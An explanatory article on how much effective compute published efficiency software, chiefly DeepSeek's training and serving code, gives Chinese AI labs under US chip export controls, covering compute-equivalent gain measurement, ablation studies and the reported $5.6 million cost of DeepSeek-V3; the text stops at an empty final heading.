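# How much effective compute published efficiency software gives AI labs under chip export controls

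## The chips, the controls and the published software

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China, citing their military uses. Chinese developers have kept training competitive models with the chips they could get, and some have published much of the software they use for training. The best known is DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. Its model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, drew attention for how little computing DeepSeek reported using to train it. Efficiency software means code and documented methods that let a given set of chips train a model, or serve it (run it for users), with less time, memory or arithmetic. A restricted lab is an AI developer, in practice a Chinese one, that export controls prevent from buying advanced chips freely. If efficiency software is free to download, it may make up for some of the computing power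 that restricted labs lose to the controls, but how much is disputed.

How much published software helps a restricted lab depends at least as much on the comparison being made as on the software. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips, about the number of Nvidia H200s that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained in 2026, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If published software halves the chip time needed for training, the lab's chips do the work of 20,000 running the old software. But if the lab's own engineers would have reached the equivalent of 16,000 without it, publication raised the lab's effective compute by a quarter. An American lab with 100,000 chips can download the same software, and if its output also doubles, it remains ten times ahead.

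### Counting compute

Developers count the arithmetic of training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each one a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. When the model makes a prediction, called the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. That adds about four operations to the first two, for a total of about six. The rule counts only active parameters because some models, including DeepSeek-V3, use only part of their parameters on any one token. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024)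 lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule yields about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The true number is somewhat higher because the rule omits the arithmetic of comparing tokens with one another.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, and a GPU hour is one such chip running for one hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Pre-training, the long first stage in which the model processes its 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million GPU hours. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU hours, or 3.7 days on that cluster. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU hours and the final tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. The much-quoted cost of $5.6 million is that total multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The lab with 10,000 chips could repeat the pre-training in 11 days if its chips were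 H800s and worked together as efficiently as DeepSeek's 2,048.

GPU hours are hard to compare across labs because chips differ in speed and labs differ in utilisation, which is the useful operations a chip performs per second as a share of its theoretical maximum. No lab reaches 100% in training, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. DeepSeek's run used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP over 2.664 million GPU hours, or about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. The H800's maximum is about 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers, which puts utilisation at roughly 35%. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the maximum is twice as high, and utilisation measured against that maximum is 17%. Two labs' utilisation figures are therefore comparable only if both are calculated against the same kind of maximum.

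The three quantities fit together:

GPU hours = training FLOP ÷ (maximum FLOP per chip per hour × utilisation)

Software can change everything on the right-hand side. A better model design lowers the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability. Arithmetic on shorter numbers raises the chip's maximum throughput. Better scheduling raises utilisation, but a lab at 35% could gain at most a factor of 2.9 that way, and realistically a good deal less. Gains from model design have no such obvious limit.

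### Mixture of experts and the KV cache

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, to process each token. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or "experts". A routing step scores how well each expert suits the token, sends the token to the highest scorers and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A few shared experts process every token. A conventional model of the same total size would need 18 times as much arithmetic per token, but that figure overstates the gain because a conventional model could probably match V3 with fewer parameters.

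The saving in arithmetic comes with greater demands on memory and communication between chips. All 671 billion parameters have to be held in memory, and at one byte each they don't fit on eight H800s. The experts are therefore spread across different chips, and tokens move between chips repeatedly as they pass through the model. If the routing step sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the others wait. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but too strong a penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek relies mainly on adding a small bias to each expert's score, which affects only the choice of experts. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

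A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones, which the model represents by two sets of numbers called keys and values. The serving software stores these in the KV cache so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users, and it can fill a chip's memory well before the chip's computing capacity is fully used. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector. The software stores only that vector and a small extra key that marks the token's position. DeepSeek-AI reports that this method performs about as well as the standard one with a much smaller cache.

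### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the first chip limits on October 7, 2022, and they took effect on October 21. They applied only to chips that could both perform more than 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and send 600 gigabytes per second to other chips (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). By default, the bureau refused licences to sell these chips to Chinese buyers.

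Nvidia's H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia then made the H800 for the Chinese market, with the same 16-bit arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links between chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of 900). The slower links kept the H800 under the second limit, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. A mixture of experts needs fast communication between chips, and much of DeepSeek's engineering went into working around the slower links.

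The bureau closed this gap with a rule announced on October 17, 2023, which took effect on November 16. The rule dropped link speed as a criterion (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). A chip needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which is performance divided by the area of the chip. The H800 now required one. The bureau's reason, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, was that chips under the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

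Nvidia's next attempt was the H20, which *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes as designed to meet the US limits for China. The 2023 rules score a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, so the old limit of 300 at 16 bits becomes 4,800. A lower tier of restrictions applies to chips that score 2,400 or more, and to dense chips that score 1,600 or more. The H20 is not dense enough for the stricter test and scores about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but full-speed links and more memory. It is therefore poor for training but decent for serving, where moving data out of memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

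| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Links (gigabytes per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | US controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 990 | 900 | 80 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 990 | 400 | 80 | Free to sell until the October 2023 rules |
| H20 | about 148 | 900 | 96 | Built for the 2023 limits; sales stopped in April 2025, allowed again three months later |
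| H200 | about 990 | 900 | 141 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

"10,000 restricted chips" can therefore mean very different things. In raw arithmetic, 10,000 H800s equal 10,000 H100s, while 10,000 H20s equal about 1,500.

As of early December 2026, US policy allows H200 sales to China under licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping them. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced default refusal with case-by-case review. One of its conditions is that shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to US customers. Washington then approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology,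 limited imports more tightly than Washington limited exports. The first H200s arrived in August under China's own import licences, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said that it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. An unknown number of chips also arrive illegally. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on December 3 that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang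 meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

### What has been published

Developers publish code, papers and model weights, and people often call all three "open source". A lab with the right chips can install working code and benefit within days. If a paper only describes a method, the lab's engineers have to rebuild it and find the mistakes, which may take months, but they don't have to search for an approach that works. Model weights, which are a model's trained parameters, are valuable to a restricted lab but are not efficiency software. A lab that downloads DeepSeek-V3's weights gets the result of 2.788 million GPU hours without using those hours itself, but its own chips run no faster and its next training run needs as much compute as before.

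DeepSeek released V3's weights together with a technical report, which belongs with the method papers because it explains the model's design and engineering. To train with 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek built a framework that saves memory and speeds up arithmetic, and it describes V3 as the first demonstration of such training on an extremely large model. It also wrote its own routines for sending tokens between chips, and reduced memory use enough to avoid splitting individual layers across chips, a common technique with high overhead. In a large cluster, each group of chips holds a few layers of the model, and batches of data move from group to group as on an assembly line, with idle gaps while one group waits for another. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, shortens these gaps and lets chips send data for one batch while they compute on another. DeepSeek puts the remaining overhead from traffic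 between experts at close to zero, provided that the ratio of computation to communication stays constant as the model grows. This largely offsets the handicap of the H800, which has slower links but full arithmetic speed. It would help a lab with H20s much less, because those chips already have fast links and are limited by their arithmetic speed.

In February 2025 DeepSeek followed up with running code, released over a single week:

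- FlashMLA computes attention over the compressed KV cache when a model generates text.
- DeepEP moves tokens between the chips that hold different experts.
- DeepGEMM multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers, the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic.
- DualPipe is the scheduling method from the report, in working form.
- EPLB decides which experts to duplicate, and on which chips to put them, so that the load stays even.
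- 3FS is a file system that feeds data to many machines at high speed.

These are components, and a lab still has to build the training system around them. FlashMLA, DeepEP and DeepGEMM were also written for Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, so they run on H800s and H20s. A lab that has moved to Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative, would have to rewrite them.

DeepSeek has since addressed part of that problem. On October 20, 2026, it released DeepInfer, the framework behind its own model services, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). At the start of December it added the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the release covers the basic computing routines, communication,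 memory management and task scheduling, under a licence that permits commercial use. DeepSeek told TechNode that the system already handles substantial live traffic on the Ascend 950, which makes it stronger evidence than a laboratory benchmark. However, the performance figures are DeepSeek's own and come from a two-hour snapshot in which most of the input was already cached.

In *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026), Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute points out that DeepSeek has not published all the parts of a full online service. The parts still partly missing include the KV cache that many machines share and the software that balances load between copies of the model. In DeepSeek's snapshot, 97.2% of input came from the cache, so a lab without an equally good shared cache should not expect the same results. Zhong also says that if more serving moves to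 Chinese chips, labs can free some of their high-end chips to develop the next models. This indirect benefit could matter a good deal to a restricted lab, even if the code made no single chip faster at training.

Chips and software are usually combined into one number, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software, relative to a stated baseline. If a lab with 10,000 chips adopts published software that is twice as efficient as its old software and 1.25 times as efficient as what its own engineers would have written, its effective compute is 20,000 chips against the first baseline and 12,500 against the second. The chips can in principle be counted, but the efficiency gain has to be estimated. The usual estimate is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which compute would have to rise, without the improvement, to match the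 result obtained with it.

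## Compute-equivalent gain and how it is measured

A compute-equivalent gain compares two ways of training a model, an old method A and a new method A′, at equal quality. For language models the measure of quality is usually the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. The gain f(C) is the number that makes this statement true:

A′ with C / f(C) FLOP matches A with C FLOP

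Suppose method A reaches a certain loss with 10^24 FLOP and method A′ reaches it with 4 × 10^23. The gain is 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^23), or 2.5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gain as a function of compute, C, because it may depend on the size of the run. The gain of 2.5 therefore applies at 10^24 FLOP, and the same two methods might differ by a factor of only 1.5 at 10^20. A gain that changes with the amount of compute is called scale-dependent.

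Conversely, a lab can ask how much compute A would need to match a run in which A′ used 10^24 FLOP. If the gain is the same at every scale, the answer is again 2.5 times as much. If the gain grows by, say, 58% with each tenfold increase in compute, the answer is 3.1 times as much. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and defined it as the extra compute the old method would need. They warn that this differs from the compute saved by the new method when the gain depends on scale. Their definition better suits a lab under export controls, because its stock of chips is roughly fixed and it wants to know how much more effective compute it can get from them.

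### From image recognition to language models

The idea of compute-equivalent gain predates the term. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the FLOP needed to train an image classifier as accurate as AlexNet, a network from 2012. They multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, reached the same accuracy in 4 passes at 0.39 billion. It needed about 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per image, for a total gain of 44.

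Hernandez and Brown used the result to estimate the growth in effective compute. The largest AI experiments of 2018 used about 300,000 times as much physical compute as those of 2012, and the efficiency gain up to 2018 was 25×. Multiplying the two gave them a 7.5-million-fold increase. They were comparing against someone who takes a 2012 model and scales it up with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They call the estimate speculative, partly because nobody can run the comparison. An old method may need an impractical amount of compute to reach a new level of quality, or may never reach it, and the ratio then loses its meaning.

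Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to techniques that developers add after the main training run, such as better prompts and access to tools. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute plus the new technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to do as well.
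4. Divide C′ by C.

These estimates of compute-equivalent gain rely on existing experiments, so they are often only lower bounds. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, trained as a checker, picked the best. The pair beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26. However, using the checker raised the compute needed to produce each answer about 200-fold, which a measure of training compute doesn't include.

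The procedure also assumes that the lab trains every model compute-optimally, with the best split between parameters and data. A baseline with a poor split makes any technique look better. Davidson and colleagues think this inflated their figure for prompts that ask a model to reason step by step, because the largest model in that comparison had too little training data for its size.

### Fewer operations and faster operations

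Software can lower the GPU hours of a training run by reducing the number of operations or by performing the same operations faster. Hernandez and Brown counted only the reduction in operations. They left out gains from lower-precision arithmetic, better utilisation and better kernels (the low-level routines that a chip runs), which can be large. The FLOP needed to reach the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier than AlexNet, fell by a factor of 10 in four years. In a public contest to train to that same accuracy as cheaply as possible, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, within a year, though some of that drop came from newer chips and cheaper cloud rental.

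FlashAttention, a published routine, shows the difference more clearly. Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with the others, and the standard version repeatedly moves a large table of scores between the chip's main memory and its processing units. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit into the chip's fast memory. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained two small language models with and without it. The gain measured in FLOP was 1.06× for the smaller model and 1.00× for the larger. Training time fell from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger, speedups of about 1.3× and 1.5×.

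A graph of loss against FLOP does not show a speedup like FlashAttention's. A new model design that reaches every loss with fewer FLOP moves the curve to the left, but FlashAttention leaves it in the same place because the model does essentially the same arithmetic. The speedup appears only on a graph of loss against GPU hours.

Much of the software DeepSeek published, like FlashAttention, is meant to save GPU time without reducing the number of operations. A lab that installed DualPipe, DeepEP and DeepGEMM's 8-bit routines would see almost no gain measured in FLOP, but possibly a large one measured in GPU hours. The mixture-of-experts design does reduce the operations per token, so a FLOP measure captures that gain.

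Speedups of this kind have a ceiling because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot be shorter than one bit, as Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Byrnes, who claims no expertise in training language models, guesses that optimising for a given set of hardware might yield a 20× speedup over a careless first implementation, and perhaps 3× over one that engineers have already improved for some months.

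Byrnes also describes an easy way to count the same gain twice. Suppose a lab with 60% utilisation buys more chips, the extra traffic between them pushes utilisation down to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. An analyst who credits the lab with a 1.5× software gain, and also counts all the new chips as if they ran at 60%, counts the engineers' work twice. A commenter on the post collected published utilisation figures for training runs between 2019 and 2025, which all lie between 30% and 55%. Engineers evidently did a great deal of work just to keep utilisation steady as clusters grew. At a restricted lab whose cluster stays the same size, similar work would instead shorten training runs.

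### Testing one technique at a time

Researchers measure what a single technique contributes by ablation, in which they remove or swap one component and leave everything else unchanged. Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, added techniques to a plain baseline, nanoGPT, which is a small open version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They used two sizes, of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every version for 50,000 steps on the same collection of web text and recorded the step at which it first reached the baseline's final loss. Since every step uses about the same number of FLOP at a given size, the gain is 50,000 divided by that number of steps. With layer normalisation, the smaller model needed about 27,000 steps, which gives a gain of 1.84×. If a version never reached the baseline's final loss, they compared how long it and the baseline each took to reach that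 version's best loss.

| Technique | What it does | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the values inside the network in a steady range | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes the distance between tokens by rotating their vectors | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention in blocks | 1.06× | 1.00× |
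| All three together | | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Shares one set of keys and values, which shrinks the KV cache | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some of the earlier ones | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three techniques compute-independent because they help at every scale, and the last two compute-dependent because they help mainly at high compute. They conclude that chip restrictions can slow progress but not stop it, because labs with little compute can still use the compute-independent techniques.

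The measurements only partly support the two labels. Layer normalisation and rotary embedding helped at both sizes, but their gains shrank as the model grew, and the combined gain from the three techniques fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two model sizes are too few to show whether that decline continues. The scores of the compute-dependent pair at the larger size are also hard to reconcile with the losses in the same results. Sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.42 against the baseline's 3.54, and a technique that beats the baseline's loss within 50,000 steps should by definition score above 1. Training also stopped early, at 50,000 steps, whereas the full-size nanoGPT needs about 600,000 to converge. A technique that speeds up early learning may help less by the end of a full run.

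The researchers did not test mixture of experts because it was impractical at these model sizes, so they estimated its gain from published results at 7× to 11×. The upper figure is the GPU hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 divided by those used for DeepSeek-V3, so it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two models.

### Why gains do not multiply

If one technique doubles efficiency and another triples it, the obvious guess is that both together give 6×. Gundlach and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested that guess on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer is the design behind almost all current language models, and it processes all the tokens of a training text at once. They changed one component at a time and found mostly small gains:

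- normalising values before each layer instead of after it: 1.87×
- using the AdamW optimiser, which adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments, instead of a simpler one: 1.67×
- rotary position embedding instead of the original method: 1.44×
- a newer activation function, the formula that decides how strongly each unit responds: 1.17×
- different schedules for slowing down learning during training: less than 1.05×

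Then they reverted four components at once (normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning schedule) to get a model close to the original Transformer of 2017. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as this model, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

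Two techniques may fix the same problem. If instability wastes 60% of a run's compute and either technique fixes it, each gives a 2.5× gain alone, and both together still give 2.5×. Removing components one by one also distorts the measurement, because developers choose the parts of a model to suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare it to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T. The gain measured for each component then includes the loss from this mismatch, which was not present in the complete older design.

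The size of the shortfall is much less certain than its direction. Gundlach and colleagues took the 1.33× from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Using individual training curves instead gave 2.7×, far closer to the predicted 3.55×, but also lowered the estimated gain over the LSTM from 7.9× to 5.9×. In the Chicago experiments, the three techniques together fell only about 5% short of the product of their single gains. Multiplying gains reported in separate papers, such as those for the techniques in DeepSeek-V3, therefore gives a rough upper limit. The true combined gain could be slightly below that limit or less than half of it.

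### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain a puzzle. An earlier study had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, yet the techniques they could test, together with published estimates for the rest, accounted for less than 100×. They suspected that some gains are much larger in large training runs than in small experiments. To check, they trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes, tuned the learning rate for each design, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

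loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest, the reducible loss, falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the 2017 version and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Because the Transformer's loss falls faster, its advantage over the LSTM grows as runs get larger. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, which is the measurement given above. At a stricter threshold of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The modern and 2017 Transformers, by contrast, had nearly the same exponent, as did Transformers trained with the two optimisers. Most of the post-2017 changes tested therefore appear to give about the same gain at any scale.

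Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, in how compute is split between parameters and data. A given number of FLOP can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found, in work known as Chinchilla after its model, that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. The two recipes give similar results in fairly small runs and diverge in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to the newer recipe gave a 3.7× gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and their formula gives about 7× at 10^23.

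Extrapolated to that 2023 level, their reconstruction gives a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360×. This is the product of 352× for the Transformer under the older recipe, 3.7× for the Chinchilla correction and about 2.6× for everything else, including 2× for mixture of experts. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, make up 88% of the total.

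At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the measured gain depends heavily on which model's run is the reference. The published fits imply that a 2017-style Transformer could match an LSTM run of that size with roughly 1/230 of the compute, but that an LSTM would need roughly 1,400 times as much compute to match a Transformer run of that size. The large totals in the reconstruction use the second measure.

The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest of these runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute, so the 2023 figures lie nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and DeepSeek-V3 is another factor of 250 beyond that. Small errors in the exponents become large errors in the total over such a range. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP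 fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total in every case, so the finding that a few changes dominate is more robust than any of the totals.

The comparison may also overstate the LSTM's disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Conversely, the changes that seemed not to depend on scale may depend on it slightly. If the small difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the modern Transformer's advantage over the 2017 version grows by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute and doubles over seven orders of magnitude.

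The experiments are also limited because they cover techniques only up to 2023. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the experiments did not include, among them multi-head latent attention and DeepSeek's method of balancing load between experts. One of the paper's authors replied that these matter but fall outside the period it studies. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how the field got to the modern Transformer, but little about the software DeepSeek has published since.

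### Whether labs with less compute gain less

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large compute budgets more than those with small ones. Their fits for the move from LSTMs to Transformers support this. If one lab has ten times the compute of another and both train LSTMs, the smaller lab's reducible loss is about 17% higher than the larger lab's. If both switch to Transformers, the gap grows to about 24%. The switch helps both labs, but the smaller lab's compute-equivalent gain is only about 40% of the larger lab's.

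But restricted labs, like everyone else, made that switch years ago. The next idea they download may not depend on scale in the same way. If its gain is the same at any scale, the ratio between the two labs does not change. Most of the post-2017 changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested seem to be of this kind.

Mixture of experts may be different. Gundlach and colleagues treat its gain as a constant 2×, based on published comparisons, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two later studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. The gain is 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20× at 10^20 FLOP in the other. These estimates are far apart, so they are better evidence that the gain grows than of how fast it grows. Forethought also mentions a technique whose gain shrinks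 with compute. Filtering out poor training text helps small runs, but one study found that with enough compute it is better not to filter at all. On that evidence, the smaller lab would gain more from filtering than the larger one.

None of these studies settles the question for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. A model has to solve some problems before it can learn from them, and Forethought notes that small models trained this way level off well below large ones. Forethought thinks these gains probably depend on scale but says no one has measured them cleanly.

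Restricted labs are also small only in comparison with larger American labs. DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is about 250 times the budget that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical for a notable model in 2023. DeepSeek can therefore use an idea that starts to help at 10^22 FLOP, which most universities cannot. A restricted lab loses the difference in gain between its own scale and that of an American lab with perhaps ten times the compute. That difference is much smaller than the difference in gain between a laboratory experiment and a frontier model.

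The historical pattern may also reflect what labs were looking for. Between 2017 and 2023 the leading developers expected their compute to keep growing rapidly, so they had good reason to pursue ideas that yield gains in large runs. Developers who expect years of scarce chips have reason to pursue other ideas, as DeepSeek did when it worked around the H800's slow links. Economists call research that follows incentives like this directed technical change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models how AI might speed up its own development, lists it among the features still to be added to the model.

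A strongly scale-dependent technique may look useless in a small experiment, so a lab that has only enough compute for small experiments may discard it. Josephson (2025), one of the Chicago researchers, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that this gives labs with more compute a lasting advantage in research. Josephson also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few labs can do the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects.

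If Josephson is right, publishing scale-dependent ideas is particularly valuable to a restricted lab. The lab may gain less from such an idea than a larger competitor does, but it is also less likely to have found the idea itself. Publishing a constant-gain technique adds less, because the lab's own engineers might well have discovered it in a small experiment.

### What a stated gain has to specify

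A number such as "2.5 times as efficient" means little without its baseline. Hernandez and Brown found that AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain over AlexNet would have been 30× instead of 44×, with no change to the newer networks. Whether efficiency seems to improve as models grow also depends on the baseline. If mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every scale, their gain over Transformers stays at 2×, while their gain over LSTMs keeps increasing with scale.

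The measure of quality can matter even more. Davidson and colleagues examined a model that Google had trained further on carefully cleaned scientific text. They estimated a gain of 5× on a test of school-level word problems and 1,700× on a test of competition mathematics, which they thought implausibly high. Such a large figure may only mean that extra training compute barely raises scores on the test, so the old method would need an enormous amount to catch up. Loss avoids some of these problems because it falls smoothly with compute, but it depends on the text used for testing and on how the software splits words into tokens. It is also a poor measure of abilities that a model gains in later training.

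Anyone who quotes a gain should state the scale at which it was measured, and preferably give gains at several scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability score, models that score as a line against the logarithm of training compute. A gain that is the same at all scales shifts the line, and one that grows with scale makes it steeper. A measurement at a single scale cannot distinguish the two, because a shifted line and a steeper line can pass through the same point. The study assumes a shift and leaves the alternative to future work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* names efficiency estimates at several scales as the data most needed to determine what better algorithms contribute.

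A statement of a gain in time or GPU hours should also include the hardware. For instance, Nvidia's older A100 cannot get the speedup that an H800 gets from 8-bit training, because it has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. With all four details, one of the results from Chicago would read: layer normalisation gives a gain of 1.42× over a GPT-2-style model without it, at 110 million parameters and 50,000 steps, for equal loss on web text, counted in FLOP and therefore the same on any chip.

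## What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million counts and whether it is credible

DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the price of one training run at an assumed rental rate for the chips. People often quote it as a measure of efficiency, but it doesn't show an efficiency gain because it has no baseline. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the chip-hours and costs below. The last column converts the chip-hours into time on the full cluster of 2,048 chips.

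| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 54 days |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 57 days |

Pre-training accounts for 96% of the total, so the figure is about right if the reported pre-training hours are accurate. The tiny post-training line covers fine-tuning on example answers and some reinforcement learning, but not the compute used to train DeepSeek's R1 series of models, from which V3 got part of its reasoning ability.

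### How people misread the figure

Right after giving the $5.6 million total, DeepSeek says it covers only the official training of V3, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". Many readers missed this. When the report came out in December 2024, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model "for less than $6 million". That sum would cover renting chips for the final training run, which produces the released model, but a lab starting from nothing could not have made V3 for that amount.

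Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that it is "deceptive" to measure a model's cost by the GPUs for its final run alone, and that the numbers people were citing were "not yet true". He later added that he meant this criticism mostly for the public reaction, since DeepSeek had itself said that its figure left out other costs.

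The confusion grew after January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 is V3 with further training. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, found that people discussing R1 often mixed up V3's pre-training with the reinforcement learning that followed. The $5.6 million does not include R1's further training. Some people also suspected DeepSeek of understating the cost.

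*DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests AI systems on research tasks, includes a case of the opposite mistake. A model checking the claim that V3 took "2,788M" GPU hours and $5.6 million correctly flagged the hours as a thousand times too high, but it wrongly labeled the dollar figure a community estimate that did not appear in DeepSeek's paper.

### Checking the hours

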